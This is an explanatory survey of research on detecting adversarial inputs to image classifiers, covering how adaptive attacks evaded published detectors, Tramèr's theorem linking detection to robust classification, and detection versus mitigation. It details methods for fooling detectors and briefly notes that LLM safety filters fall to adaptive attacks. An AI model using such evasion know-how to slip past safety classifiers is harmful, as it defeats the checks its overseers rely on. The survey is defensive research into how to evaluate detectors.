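An adaptive attacker can instead change the 300 pixels by 0.131 and the 484 by 0.081. The classifier's total still falls by 3.92, but the detector's total does not change. The L2 distance from the original picture rises only from 2.80 to 2.88.

Evading the detector takes little extra effort because the picture can change in 784 independent ways and the detector's rule blocks only one of them. Real detectors are more complicated than a weighted sum, so evading them can take more effort. But many of them compute their score from the same activations that the attack manipulates. A detector that is itself a neural network is also vulnerable to adversarial inputs, like the model it protects. Among the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested in 2017, those built from neural networks were the least effective.

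### Ten detectors, all evaded

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from seven papers and evaded every one. By their count, five of the ten made the model no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple data. They measured difficulty by the average L2 distance between the original images and the successful adversarial ones, with and without the detector.

Three of the ten were learned detectors, which are networks trained to recognise adversarial images. Grosse and colleagues added an "adversarial" class to the classifier itself, and Zhitao Gong and colleagues trained a separate network. Both detectors caught about 98% of fixed Carlini-Wagner attacks on MNIST, but attacks that took the detector into account succeeded every time. The table shows how much successful attacks had to change MNIST images on average.

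| Defence | Average L2 distance |
|---|---|
| None | 2.05 |
| Blurring the image before classifying it | No increase |
| Extra "adversarial" class | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | 2.31 |
| Disagreement across dropout runs | 3.68 |
| Kernel density | 3.81 |

Evading kernel density detection required a noticeably larger change to the digit images, raising the L2 distance from 2.05 to 3.81. A distance of 2.05 is equivalent to turning about four black pixels fully white, and 3.81 to turning 14 or 15 white. At 3.81, people begin to see that something is wrong with the digit. The attack still worked, even though it aimed for a density above that of half the training images. On CIFAR-10, the attacker did not need to adapt, because fixed attacks already tended to raise the density.

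Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues designed the third learned detector, which takes the activations of a network's inner layers as input. It detected 99% of images from FGSM and the saliency-map attack on CIFAR-10. Against the fixed Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81% of adversarial images and flagged 28% of normal ones. The adaptive attack evaded it completely. This raised the average distance from the original images by a third, from 0.169 to 0.227, but the changes were still far too small to see.

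The remaining detectors failed for more specific reasons. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, which in effect checked the blank border of MNIST pictures, missed attacks that did not change the rarely used patterns. Another defence gave the classifier only the 25 most important patterns. This made one simple network almost three times as hard to attack, but an ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to attack. A third combined several tests on inner layers and rejected an image if it failed any of them. After being retrained to detect Carlini-Wagner attacks, it rejected 92% of normal images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

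Keeping the detector's parameters secret gave little protection. Carlini and Wagner split the MNIST training images in half, trained a network with Grosse and colleagues' detector on each half, and made adversarial images using only the first network. These images fooled the second network and its detector 98% of the time. Their average distance from the original images was 5.3, compared with 5.1 when neither network had a detector, an increase of about 4%. Both distances are larger than they would be if the attack did not have to transfer between networks. Against the kernel density detector, an attacker with 5% of the training images did as well as one with full access.

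### Why a failed attack proves little

One successful attack shows that a detector can fail, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the search may have missed an input that would have worked.

When Carlini and Wagner first attacked dropout disagreement, the detector still caught 60% of their adversarial images. They traced the attack's failure to a mismatch of scale. The disagreement score depends on class probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, but the attack is designed for numbers that vary much less, so no value of the constant *c* could balance the two. They then rewrote the attack to look for images that many dropout networks gave the same wrong label, which left the detector no disagreement to measure. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time.

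The first result alone made the detector look stronger than it was, but the detector did force attackers to make larger changes. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between original and adversarial images rose about fivefold, to 1.1, although the changes remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken, and considered randomness the most promising direction for later work.

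Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that such failed searches were common. They examined nine defenses from papers at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, that were presented as robust to attackers with full knowledge of them but had no mathematical proof. Most of these defenses tried to classify adversarial inputs correctly rather than detect them. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients, which do not lead an attacker to the adversarial inputs that exist.

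Gradients can be unreliable for several reasons. A step such as rounding has no useful gradient, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. Random steps give a different gradient each time. Very long computations can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing gradients with approximations and averaged the random ones. Their attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

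### The dispute over LID

One of the seven papers, Ma and colleagues' study of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), had included an adaptive test. They added an LID penalty to the Carlini-Wagner attack and ran it on 1,000 normal images from each data set. When the detector used one layer of the network, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. When the detector used every layer, the attack failed on every image. Ma and colleagues concluded that including LID in the attack did not make detection harder, and contrasted this with kernel density, which Carlini and Wagner had evaded in the same way.

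Athalye and colleagues interpret the high failure rate as a sign that the search got stuck. This version of the attack sets no limit on the size of the change, so a successful input always exists. The attacker could replace the photograph of a truck with an ordinary photograph of a ship, which the model would classify as a ship and the detector would normally pass. Since the attack fails nearly every time even though it could succeed, its failures are little evidence of the detector's strength.

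Athalye and colleagues examined attacks that penalised local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) and found that the resulting images either failed to fool the model or still raised an alarm. The attacks probably failed because the gradient gives the direction that would lower the LID if the image kept its current neighbours. As the image moves, other examples become its nearest neighbours, and that direction no longer lowers the LID.

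They did not repair the adaptive attack, because an attack that ignored the detector was enough. They made adversarial images that the model misclassified with high confidence. Changes of at most 0.015 per pixel, or about four brightness levels out of 255, cut the model's accuracy to 2%. The LID detector passed 97% of these images as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered test images.

The test used two detectors, one that Ma and colleagues had trained on Carlini-Wagner images and one that Athalye and colleagues trained on FGSM images. Lu and colleagues similarly found that LID detected far fewer Carlini-Wagner images as the attack's confidence setting rose, though the detection rates they measured did not fall as low as in this test.

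Ma and colleagues wrote that their main goal was to characterise adversarial inputs rather than to offer a pure defence, which would require stronger assumptions about the attacker. They also left robust detection across different levels of attack confidence to future work. Their measurements remain valid for the attacks they used, all at default settings. The later result undermines the broader idea that adversarial inputs in general have a high LID, and makes it more likely that high LID is a by-product of certain attacks. Neither paper shows how large a change an attack aimed directly at LID would need, because neither team got such an attack to work.

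### Outvoting the neighbours

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors is also hard to attack using gradients. Only the *k* nearest stored examples vote, so a small change to the input usually leaves the votes unchanged and the gradient at zero. Papernot and McDaniel, who proposed the method, tried an adaptive attack that avoids this problem by making the input's first-layer activations resemble those of one chosen image from another class. In a later replication on MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, Deep k-Nearest Neighbors still classified 88.9% of the attacked images correctly.

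That replication comes from Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner's *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. They argued that the attacker only needs enough neighbours from the wrong class, so copying one image is stricter than necessary. They replaced the all-or-nothing vote with a smooth curve with a useful gradient, and included every layer. With the same limit of 0.2 per pixel, accuracy fell from 98.8% on clean images to 17.4% under attack.

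| Images | Accuracy | Average L2 distance | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.8% | None | 0.66 |
| Earlier attack, up to 0.2 per pixel | 88.9% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| New attack, up to 0.2 per pixel | 17.4% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| New attack, L2 distance kept small | 0% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| New attack, larger L2 budget | 0.6% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

The distances and credibilities for the attacks are averages over successful adversarial images only. At 0.3 per pixel, accuracy reached zero.

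The attacked images usually had low credibility, so a threshold could still catch many of them. Sitawarin and Wagner tried rejecting every image with a credibility below 0.1. Accuracy on clean images fell to 91.2%, because the rule rejected about 8% of all clean images that the method would have classified correctly. That is a large drop for MNIST, where ordinary networks exceed 99%. The rule also missed 28% of the adversarial images at a limit of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3.

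These miss rates probably understate the problem, since the attack did not try to raise credibility. The last row of the table shows that credibility can rise substantially when the attacker has a larger budget. However, some of the images may not be true errors, because a few altered 4s have a closed top and a person might also read them as 9s.

Sitawarin and Wagner show an attacked image of a 6 that the method misread as a 5. Most of its neighbours in the first layer were still 6s, but nearly all its neighbours in the last layer were 5s. The method got the digit wrong because the evidence from later layers outweighed the evidence from the first.

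### Feature distance in 2026

Newer detectors based on distance in feature space have the same weakness. Borji found that a Mahalanobis detector caught all of the heavily altered images that a CIFAR-10 network still labelled correctly. Borji then added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's objective with a weight λ, so the attack pulled each image's activations back toward the normal activations for its class.

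| Weight λ | Model keeps the label | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% |

A weight of 0.001 reduced detection from 100% to zero without lowering the attack's success rate. The average L2 distance between the images and their originals barely changed, from 12.02 to 12.05. A second detector, which Borji fitted on separate data and did not use in the attack, also flagged none of the images. An attacker may therefore need to know only that the defender measures feature distance, not the exact averages and covariance.

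Borji then tried detectors that used a different layer or gave each class its own covariance. An attack that penalised distance in two layers evaded all of them too. The attack's success depended on the weight, λ, given to the penalty. At λ = 1, the penalty outweighed the rest of the objective, and the attack succeeded only 11% of the time. A researcher who tried only that value might have reported that the model withstood adaptive attack.

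These images have large, visible changes and keep their correct label, so the result does not directly measure how hard it is to hide a small change that causes an error. *Learning to Verify* (November 2026) tests this on a simplified Mahalanobis detector that ignores correlations between activations. On CIFAR-10, attacks that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 fooled the classifier and passed the detector 100% of the time.

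Filters for language models have the same weakness. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites two studies, one of eight published defences and one of twelve, in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time. The detector in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) flagged none of the inputs from a strong attack, even though the attack did not target that detector.

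### Training a detector on adaptive attacks

If detectors fail because they were never trained on attacks that target them, a defender could train one on such attacks. *Learning to Verify* describes a detector trained this way. The classifier stays fixed, and a second network, the verifier, starts as a copy of it. In each round of training, an attack searches for images that fool both the classifier and the current verifier. The verifier then learns to give these images their original labels.

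In use, the classifier predicts a class and the verifier gives a probability for that class. The score is one minus that probability. If the classifier predicts "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 10%, the score is 0.9. Each predicted class has its own threshold, set so that about 5% of normal images score above it.

The researchers attacked the verifier and four simpler detectors, with an attack designed for each one. They kept only images that the classifier assigned a wrong label chosen in advance, and checked that the changes to every image stayed within the attack's limit. The table shows the share of these images that the detector did not flag, averaged over three training runs. The first five rows use attacks with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, and the last uses an attack with an L2 limit of 3.0. STL-10 is a set of photographs in ten classes, like CIFAR-10 but with larger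 images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Simplified Mahalanobis distance | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| Verifier, L2 attack | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

The four simpler detectors did far worse than chance on CIFAR-10, with AUCs between 0.01 and 0.03. They almost always scored an adversarial image as more normal than a real one.

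The verifier did much better but still missed more than half the attacks. With a single threshold and a 5% false-positive rate, it detected 39% of attacks on CIFAR-10. With a separate threshold for each class, it detected about 43%, with a false-positive rate of 5.6%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 22%.

Adaptive training explains nearly all of the improvement. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, removing it raised the share of attacks that passed from 53.8% to 99.8% and lowered the AUC from 0.82 to 0.01. In the full method, the training attacks also imitate the activation patterns of the target class, which made detection slightly worse. Without that imitation, 51.1% of attacks passed on CIFAR-10, compared with 57.2% for the full method, but the verifier became less accurate on clean images.

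The verifier's performance also depended on the type of attack. It did about equally well against two attacks not used in its training, but both had the same 8/255 per-pixel limit and also followed gradients. Against the L2 attack, it missed 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

Part of the drop may come from the L2 attack's larger budget rather than from the change in distance measure. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.7. An L2 limit of 3.0 allows considerably more change. STL-10 pictures are originally 96 by 96 pixels, and the same calculation at that size gives about 5.2. If the researchers kept the original size, the L2 limit of 3.0 was the stricter of the two, which could explain why the verifier did better against the L2 attack on STL-10.

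The pass rates may also understate how often a real attacker would evade the detector, because each test required the attack to produce one particular wrong label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label could try several and submit the input that passed most easily.

### What a credible test contains

A test against an adaptive attacker has to show that the attack itself was working. Athalye and colleagues list five signs that it was not:

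- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps, which should be at least as strong.
- An attacker who sees only the model's answers does better than one who sees its parameters.
- Random search within the budget finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack misses.
- The attack still fails on some inputs when the budget has no limit.
- A much larger budget does not bring more success.

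The signs sometimes appear in a defence's own published results. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences in Athalye and colleagues' study, turned each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones to stop small changes from adding up. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but 67% on adversarial images made on a different model, even though that attacker knew less. A better white-box attack reduced accuracy to 30%.

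An adaptive attack also has to target the quantity the detector actually computes. The attack Cohen and colleagues used to test their influence detector did not do this. Athalye and colleagues add that the attack should come after the design is final. If the designers change the detector in response to an attack, they need to attack the new version too.

A claim that a detector withstands attack must state the attacker's knowledge and resources, so that others can check it. Athalye and colleagues would at least let the attacker know the model's design and training method and send it queries. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing. If equally small changes to the input defeat two defences, the one that takes ten seconds to attack is no more secure than the one that takes one second.

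When researchers test a detector with several attacks, they should count it as failing on an input if any of the attacks succeeds. Suppose one attack evades the detector on half of the images and another evades it on the other half. The detection rate is 50% against each attack separately, but an attacker who tried both on every image would always evade the detector.

Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to publish their code and to report true-positive and false-positive rates, preferably including the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. They had no code for seven of the ten detectors they tested, even after contacting the designers, and had to rebuild those seven themselves.

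GraphRectify, the method for moving a detector from one network to another, meets some of these standards. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who also wrote *Learning to Verify*, attacked the classifier and detector together in tests on three data sets. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 9%. The detector's average AUC was 0.877, and at a fixed threshold it judged 71% of images correctly. The paper does not report what share of successful attacks passed the detector, and all the attacks were limited to changes of 8/255 per pixel.

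Two details suggest that stronger attacks would lower the AUC. First, the attacks always gave equal weight to fooling the classifier and evading the detector, whereas Borji's results changed drastically with the weight. Second, the AUC was lowest against FGSM, which takes one step, at 0.836, and highest against an attack with 100 steps, at 0.912. This pattern is the first of the five warning signs. However, FGSM probably failed to fool the classifier more often, and if those failed attempts counted toward the AUC, they may have lowered it by looking more normal.

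The comparison with *Learning to Verify* gives more reason for doubt. GraphRectify trained only on attacks against the classifier, yet its detector kept an AUC of 0.877 when later attacks targeted the detector directly. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained their verifier without adaptive attacks, its AUC fell to 0.01. The two detectors work differently, so this contrast doesn't prove that the GraphRectify attacks were weak. Running the November attacks on GraphRectify would be a simple test.

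## Is detecting adversarial inputs easier in principle than classifying them correctly?

Attackers have evaded many detectors, but that doesn't show that every future detector will fail. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, the option to reject inputs can at most double the perturbation budget a classifier can withstand. This limit holds even though detection looks like the easier task, since a detector only has to flag a tampered picture of a panda, while a robust classifier has to label it correctly.

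### Robust risk with and without rejection

The theorem treats a model and its detector as one system, which either labels an input or rejects it. Let *y* be the correct label of a normal input *x*, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between *x* and an altered version x′. For a classifier *f* that must always answer, the robust risk at distance *e* is

R(f, e) = share of normal inputs x for which some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ e has f(x′) ≠ y

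For a system *g* that may reject, the robust risk with rejection is

R_rej(g, e) = share of normal inputs x for which g(x) ≠ y, or some x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ e has g(x′) equal to a wrong label

Rejecting an altered input counts as a success, but rejecting an unaltered one counts as an error, because otherwise a system that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

Suppose a system mislabels or rejects 6 of 100 unaltered pictures. For 14 of the others, an attacker can find at least one change within the budget that makes the system accept a wrong label. The robust risk with rejection is then 20%, even if the system catches nearly all the other changes to those 14 pictures.

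### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's theorem starts with a system that has a certain robust risk with rejection at distance *e*. From it, one can build a classifier that never rejects and whose robust risk at distance e/2 is no higher. The classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs is no higher than the system's either. It handles an input x′ as follows:

1. Run the system on x′. If the system gives a label, use that label.
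2. If the system rejects x′, search all inputs within e/2 of x′ for one that it accepts, and use that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

Suppose each input is a single number. Normal inputs of class A lie at 10 and those of class B at 20. The system labels numbers from 8 to 12 as A and those from 18 to 22 as B, and rejects all others. It is robust at distance 6, because moving a normal input by up to 6 never gives it the other class's label.

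The new classifier therefore has to withstand changes of up to 3. If an attacker moves the input from 10 to 13, the system rejects it, and the classifier searches from 10 to 16. The only accepted numbers in that range are 10 to 12, so it correctly answers A. If the attacker moves the input to 15 instead, the system still detects the tampering and rejects the input, but the search now runs from 12 to 18 and finds both an A and a B, so the classifier may not recover the correct answer.

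The general proof shows that whenever the classifier fails on a normal input *x*, the original system fails on it too. Suppose the classifier gives a wrong label to some x′ within e/2 of *x*. There are three ways this can happen:

- The system accepted x′ with a wrong label. Since x′ is within *e* of *x*, the system is not robust on *x*.
- The system rejected x′, and the search found an accepted input x″ with a wrong label. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x″) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, x″) ≤ e/2 + e/2 = e, so again the system is not robust on *x*.
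- The search found no accepted input. But *x* itself is within e/2 of x′, so the system must have rejected *x*, which counts as an error.

### Error-correcting codes and the converse

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can handle transmission errors. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets an invalid string such as 110 and can tell there was an error. The receiver corrects it by picking the closest valid string, which works for one flip but not for two. If two flips turn 000 into 110, the receiver wrongly picks 111.

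The converse theorem builds a detector from a classifier that is robust at distance e/2. The detector runs the classifier on an input, searches everything within e/2 of it for a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. To get a wrong label past this detector, an attacker would need an input for which the classifier gives that same wrong label to everything within e/2. If that input were within e of the original, the point halfway between them would be within e/2 of both. The classifier would give that point the wrong label, so it would not be robust at the original input.

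This detector rejects any input that lies too close to a class boundary, even if the classifier labels it correctly, so its accuracy on unaltered data may fall to the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr states the converse for every distance, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists for L2 and L-infinity distances on real-valued inputs, but not for some other distances. For example, if the distance is the number of words changed in a text, no text lies halfway between two texts that differ by one word.

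### A slow search that needs no extra data

The classifier in the theorem is not a practical defence because it may have to search too many pictures. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a search distance of 4/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values can take up to nine levels, which allows up to about 10²⁹³¹ pictures. A gradient search might find an accepted picture quickly, since any one will do, but it is not guaranteed to.

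The construction needs no more training data, however, because it uses the trained detector unchanged and does all its extra work when an input arrives. This matters because data seems to limit robust classifiers more than computing power does. Tramèr cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, on one artificial task, robust classification needs more data than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can make a network resist the attacks on all its training images, but much of that robustness does not carry over to new images.

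A very strong detection result is therefore suspicious. If it implies a slow classifier far more robust than any known, then either the detector's designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification, or their attacks were too weak. We can't tell which from the theorem, because nobody has proved that a slow search can't make a classifier more robust. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, point to a shift in industry toward using more computation for safety after training. If such methods made image classifiers much more robust, the implied breakthroughs would be less surprising.

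Some known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. On certain tasks, any classifier that is accurate on normal inputs must have a high robust risk at some distance. By the theorem, any equally accurate detector must then have a high robust risk at twice that distance. (The paper gives half the distance, which does not follow from the theorem.) Limits that apply only when computing time is restricted do not carry over, because the classifier in the theorem may be slow.

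### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors and compared each implied classifier with the most robust real classifier he had for the same kind of images. Where a paper did not report robust risk, he estimated an upper limit by adding the detector's false-positive rate, the share of attacks it missed and the model's ordinary error rate. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5%, which total 44% and imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The implied accuracy could be higher because the sum may count some images twice.

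For example, the reported results for Miller, Wang and Kesidis's detector amount to a robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 2.9 in L2 distance, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 13 brightness levels out of 255. The theorem implies that a slow classifier exists with 75% accuracy against changes half that size, up to 1.45. The best classifier actually built reached 30% at that distance.

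The table shows eight of the detectors, including Roth and colleagues' statistical test.

| Detector | Images | Detector's budget | Implied accuracy at half the budget | Real classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST | L-infinity, 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | L2, 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller, Wang and Kesidis | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
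| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | L2, 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L-infinity, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the real one. Tramèr describes all twelve implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art, but their margins vary. The one implied by Feinman and colleagues' detector was better by seven percentage points, and the one implied by an ImageNet detector by only two (7% against 5%). The real ImageNet classifiers dated from 2019, so newer ones might have narrowed the gaps there.

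The comparison treats the detection rates as if they came from the worst possible attack, but most came from fixed attacks. The comparison therefore tests whether a detector could be as secure as its results suggest, not whether its designers measured correctly. Tramèr also chose detectors partly because their results were easy to convert, and had to leave out papers that reported only an AUC, so 12 of 14 does not estimate the proportion among detectors in general.

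A detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a reported robust accuracy of at least 74% on MNIST against changes of up to 8.9 in L2 distance. That budget is too large to make sense because it is much more than the average distance from an MNIST picture to the nearest picture of a different digit. An attacker could often substitute a real picture of another digit.

Certified defences allow a cleaner comparison because their accuracy is mathematically proven, so a weak attack cannot inflate it. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both budgets were doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. These results fit the factor of two closely, but they do not confirm that it limits practical systems. With unlimited time, a robust classifier could be certified by checking every input within the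 budget, so it would not be surprising if a slow classifier beat the certified records.

### The comparison with current classifiers

Classifiers have improved since 2022, but not enough to change most of the CIFAR-10 comparisons. The best robust accuracy at 8/255 on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, was 73.71% as of April 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists another model at 75.28%, but RobustBench reports 73.10% for it after a stronger attack.

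A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so these records also cap the same models' accuracy at larger budgets. The Mahalanobis detector implies robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255, and a detector by Li, Bradshaw and Sharma implies 80% at 13/255. Both figures are above the record for the easier budget of 8/255. The gap at the larger budgets is probably wider, because accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports robust accuracy of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255 and 22% at 16/255 for a small CIFAR-10 network.

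Two more detectors still imply classifiers more robust than any in Bunzel's survey. Yin and colleagues' detector implies 90% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 0.85, while the best classifier in the survey reached 87.28% at the smaller distance of 0.5. Ma and Liu's detector implies 96% at an L-infinity distance of 2/255, while none of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers surveyed for L-infinity attacks exceeds 95.3% even on unaltered pictures.

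The detector by Miller, Wang and Kesidis is harder to update because the standard L2 ranking covers only a distance of 0.5, not 1.45. Feinman and colleagues' detector had a small lead in 2022, but newer classifiers may have overtaken it.

The record at 8/255 also depended on 300 million additional synthetic training images. The theorem turns a detector into a classifier without any new data, so a detector trained only on CIFAR-10 would imply a classifier even more surprising than the accuracies suggest.

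### Where the theorem does not apply

The proof adds two distances, so it works only if the budget is measured by a distance that obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which are like stickers on part of a picture, does not obey it. Suppose an attacker puts a 5 × 5 patch in one corner of a 32 × 32 picture and the search then changes a 5 × 5 patch in the opposite corner. Each change covers 25 pixels, but the smallest single patch that covers both is the whole picture, or 1,024 pixels.

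The theorem covers text attacks that limit the number of word swaps, because the number of changed words is a true distance. The implied classifier has to withstand only half that many swaps, so if the limit is one word, it only has to handle unaltered text. A free rewrite that keeps the meaning has no agreed distance, so the theorem does not clearly apply to it.

The theorem also assumes an attacker who finds the worst change within the budget. A detector could catch nearly every attack from people who have not studied it, but that would not imply that a good classifier exists. The theorem does not cover stateful detectors, whose response to an input depends on earlier queries.

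The definition of robust risk with rejection also has a practical weakness, because it does not penalize rejecting an altered input, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) point out in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that a system can then score well by rejecting many barely altered inputs that it could have classified correctly. They instead penalize rejection, most heavily for the smallest changes. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced the total loss by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

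### Abstaining on arbitrary inputs

Some attackers don't try to keep their inputs close to the originals. Spammers, for example, have hidden explicit images from filters by laying large coloured rectangles over them. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proved a guarantee against attackers who may submit any inputs they like. The learner sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which to answer, and may abstain on the rest.

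The classifier needs both the option to abstain and a batch of inputs to examine together. Without abstention, it would have to guess the labels of inputs unlike anything in its training data. Without the batch, an attacker could find a single input that the classifier gets wrong and submit it a thousand times. Each copy may look normal on its own, but a dense cluster of inputs where there are no training examples is suspicious.

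Their algorithm, Rejectron, works with a fixed class of possible rules, such as all intervals on a line:

1. Train a classifier *h* from the class on the labelled data.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with *h* on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no remaining rule disagrees with *h* on more than a share ε of the test inputs.

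The true rule belongs to the class and fits the training data. If *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs the algorithm still accepted, the true rule would be one of the rules that step 2 looks for, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also rejects few normal inputs, because it never rejects a training example and normal test inputs come from the same source as the training data.

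With *n* training and *n* test inputs, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Here *d* is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For intervals it is 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one. With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 test inputs and δ = 1%, ε is 7.6%, so at most 7.6% of the test inputs receive a wrong label, and the algorithm rejects at most 7.6% of the test inputs as they were before any tampering. With a million of each, ε is 0.9%.

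Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm can do better in general. Halving the combined rate of errors and false rejections takes about four times as many training and test inputs.

The guarantee is of little use for large neural networks. Their VC dimension usually exceeds the number of training examples, which makes ε greater than 100%. The proof also assumes that the true rule belongs to the chosen class and does not change between training and use, and that the learner can find the best-fitting rule in the class. Even if these assumptions hold, a rejection rate near 1% would produce mostly false alarms on a system where attacks are rare.

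### Detecting an attack or answering correctly anyway

Gluch and Goldwasser compare detection with mitigation, in which the defender may replace the model's answers with better ones. In both, the trainer publishes a model, the attacker studies it and sends a batch of inputs, and the defender decides whether to raise an alarm. A mitigating defender also returns answers, which must be mostly correct unless it raises an alarm.

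For classification, they proved that a detector exists exactly when a mitigator does. To turn a detector into a mitigator, the defender passes on the model's own answers along with any alarm. To turn a mitigator into a detector, the defender runs the mitigator and raises an alarm if it does, or if its answers differ too often from the model's. If the model and the mitigator are each wrong on at most 2% of normal inputs, they differ on at most 4%, so a larger difference suggests an attack.

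Unlike Tramèr's theorem, this result needs no slow search and no limit on how far an input may be altered. The mitigator also has an easier task than Tramèr's classifier, because it may raise an alarm when it cannot answer, while the classifier must always give a label.

The equivalence does not hold for generative models, such as chatbots, because a question can have many correct answers. Two good models will often give different ones, so a defender who compared their answers would constantly raise false alarms. Gluch and Goldwasser constructed a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming that three standard kinds of cryptographic tool exist.

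In this task, every input has a difficulty level, and a correct answer to an input at level *k* is a new input at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on *K* examples can answer inputs up to about level *K*. The attacker starts with an easy input and keeps feeding the model its own answers until the model fails. The attacker then encrypts the input the model failed on and submits it. Half of all normal inputs are also encrypted, so the defender can't tell that this one is unusually hard.

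A defender that uses mitigation doesn't need to tell whether an input is adversarial. It collects a number of fresh examples proportional to √K, far fewer than the original training required, and uses them to build a slightly stronger model, unseen by the attacker, that can answer the input.

The proof shows that such a task can exist, but the task is artificial, and the proof gives no evidence that attacks on real chatbots have the same structure. Gluch and Goldwasser also assume an honest trainer. They leave open whether detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification when the trainer may have hidden a backdoor in the model.
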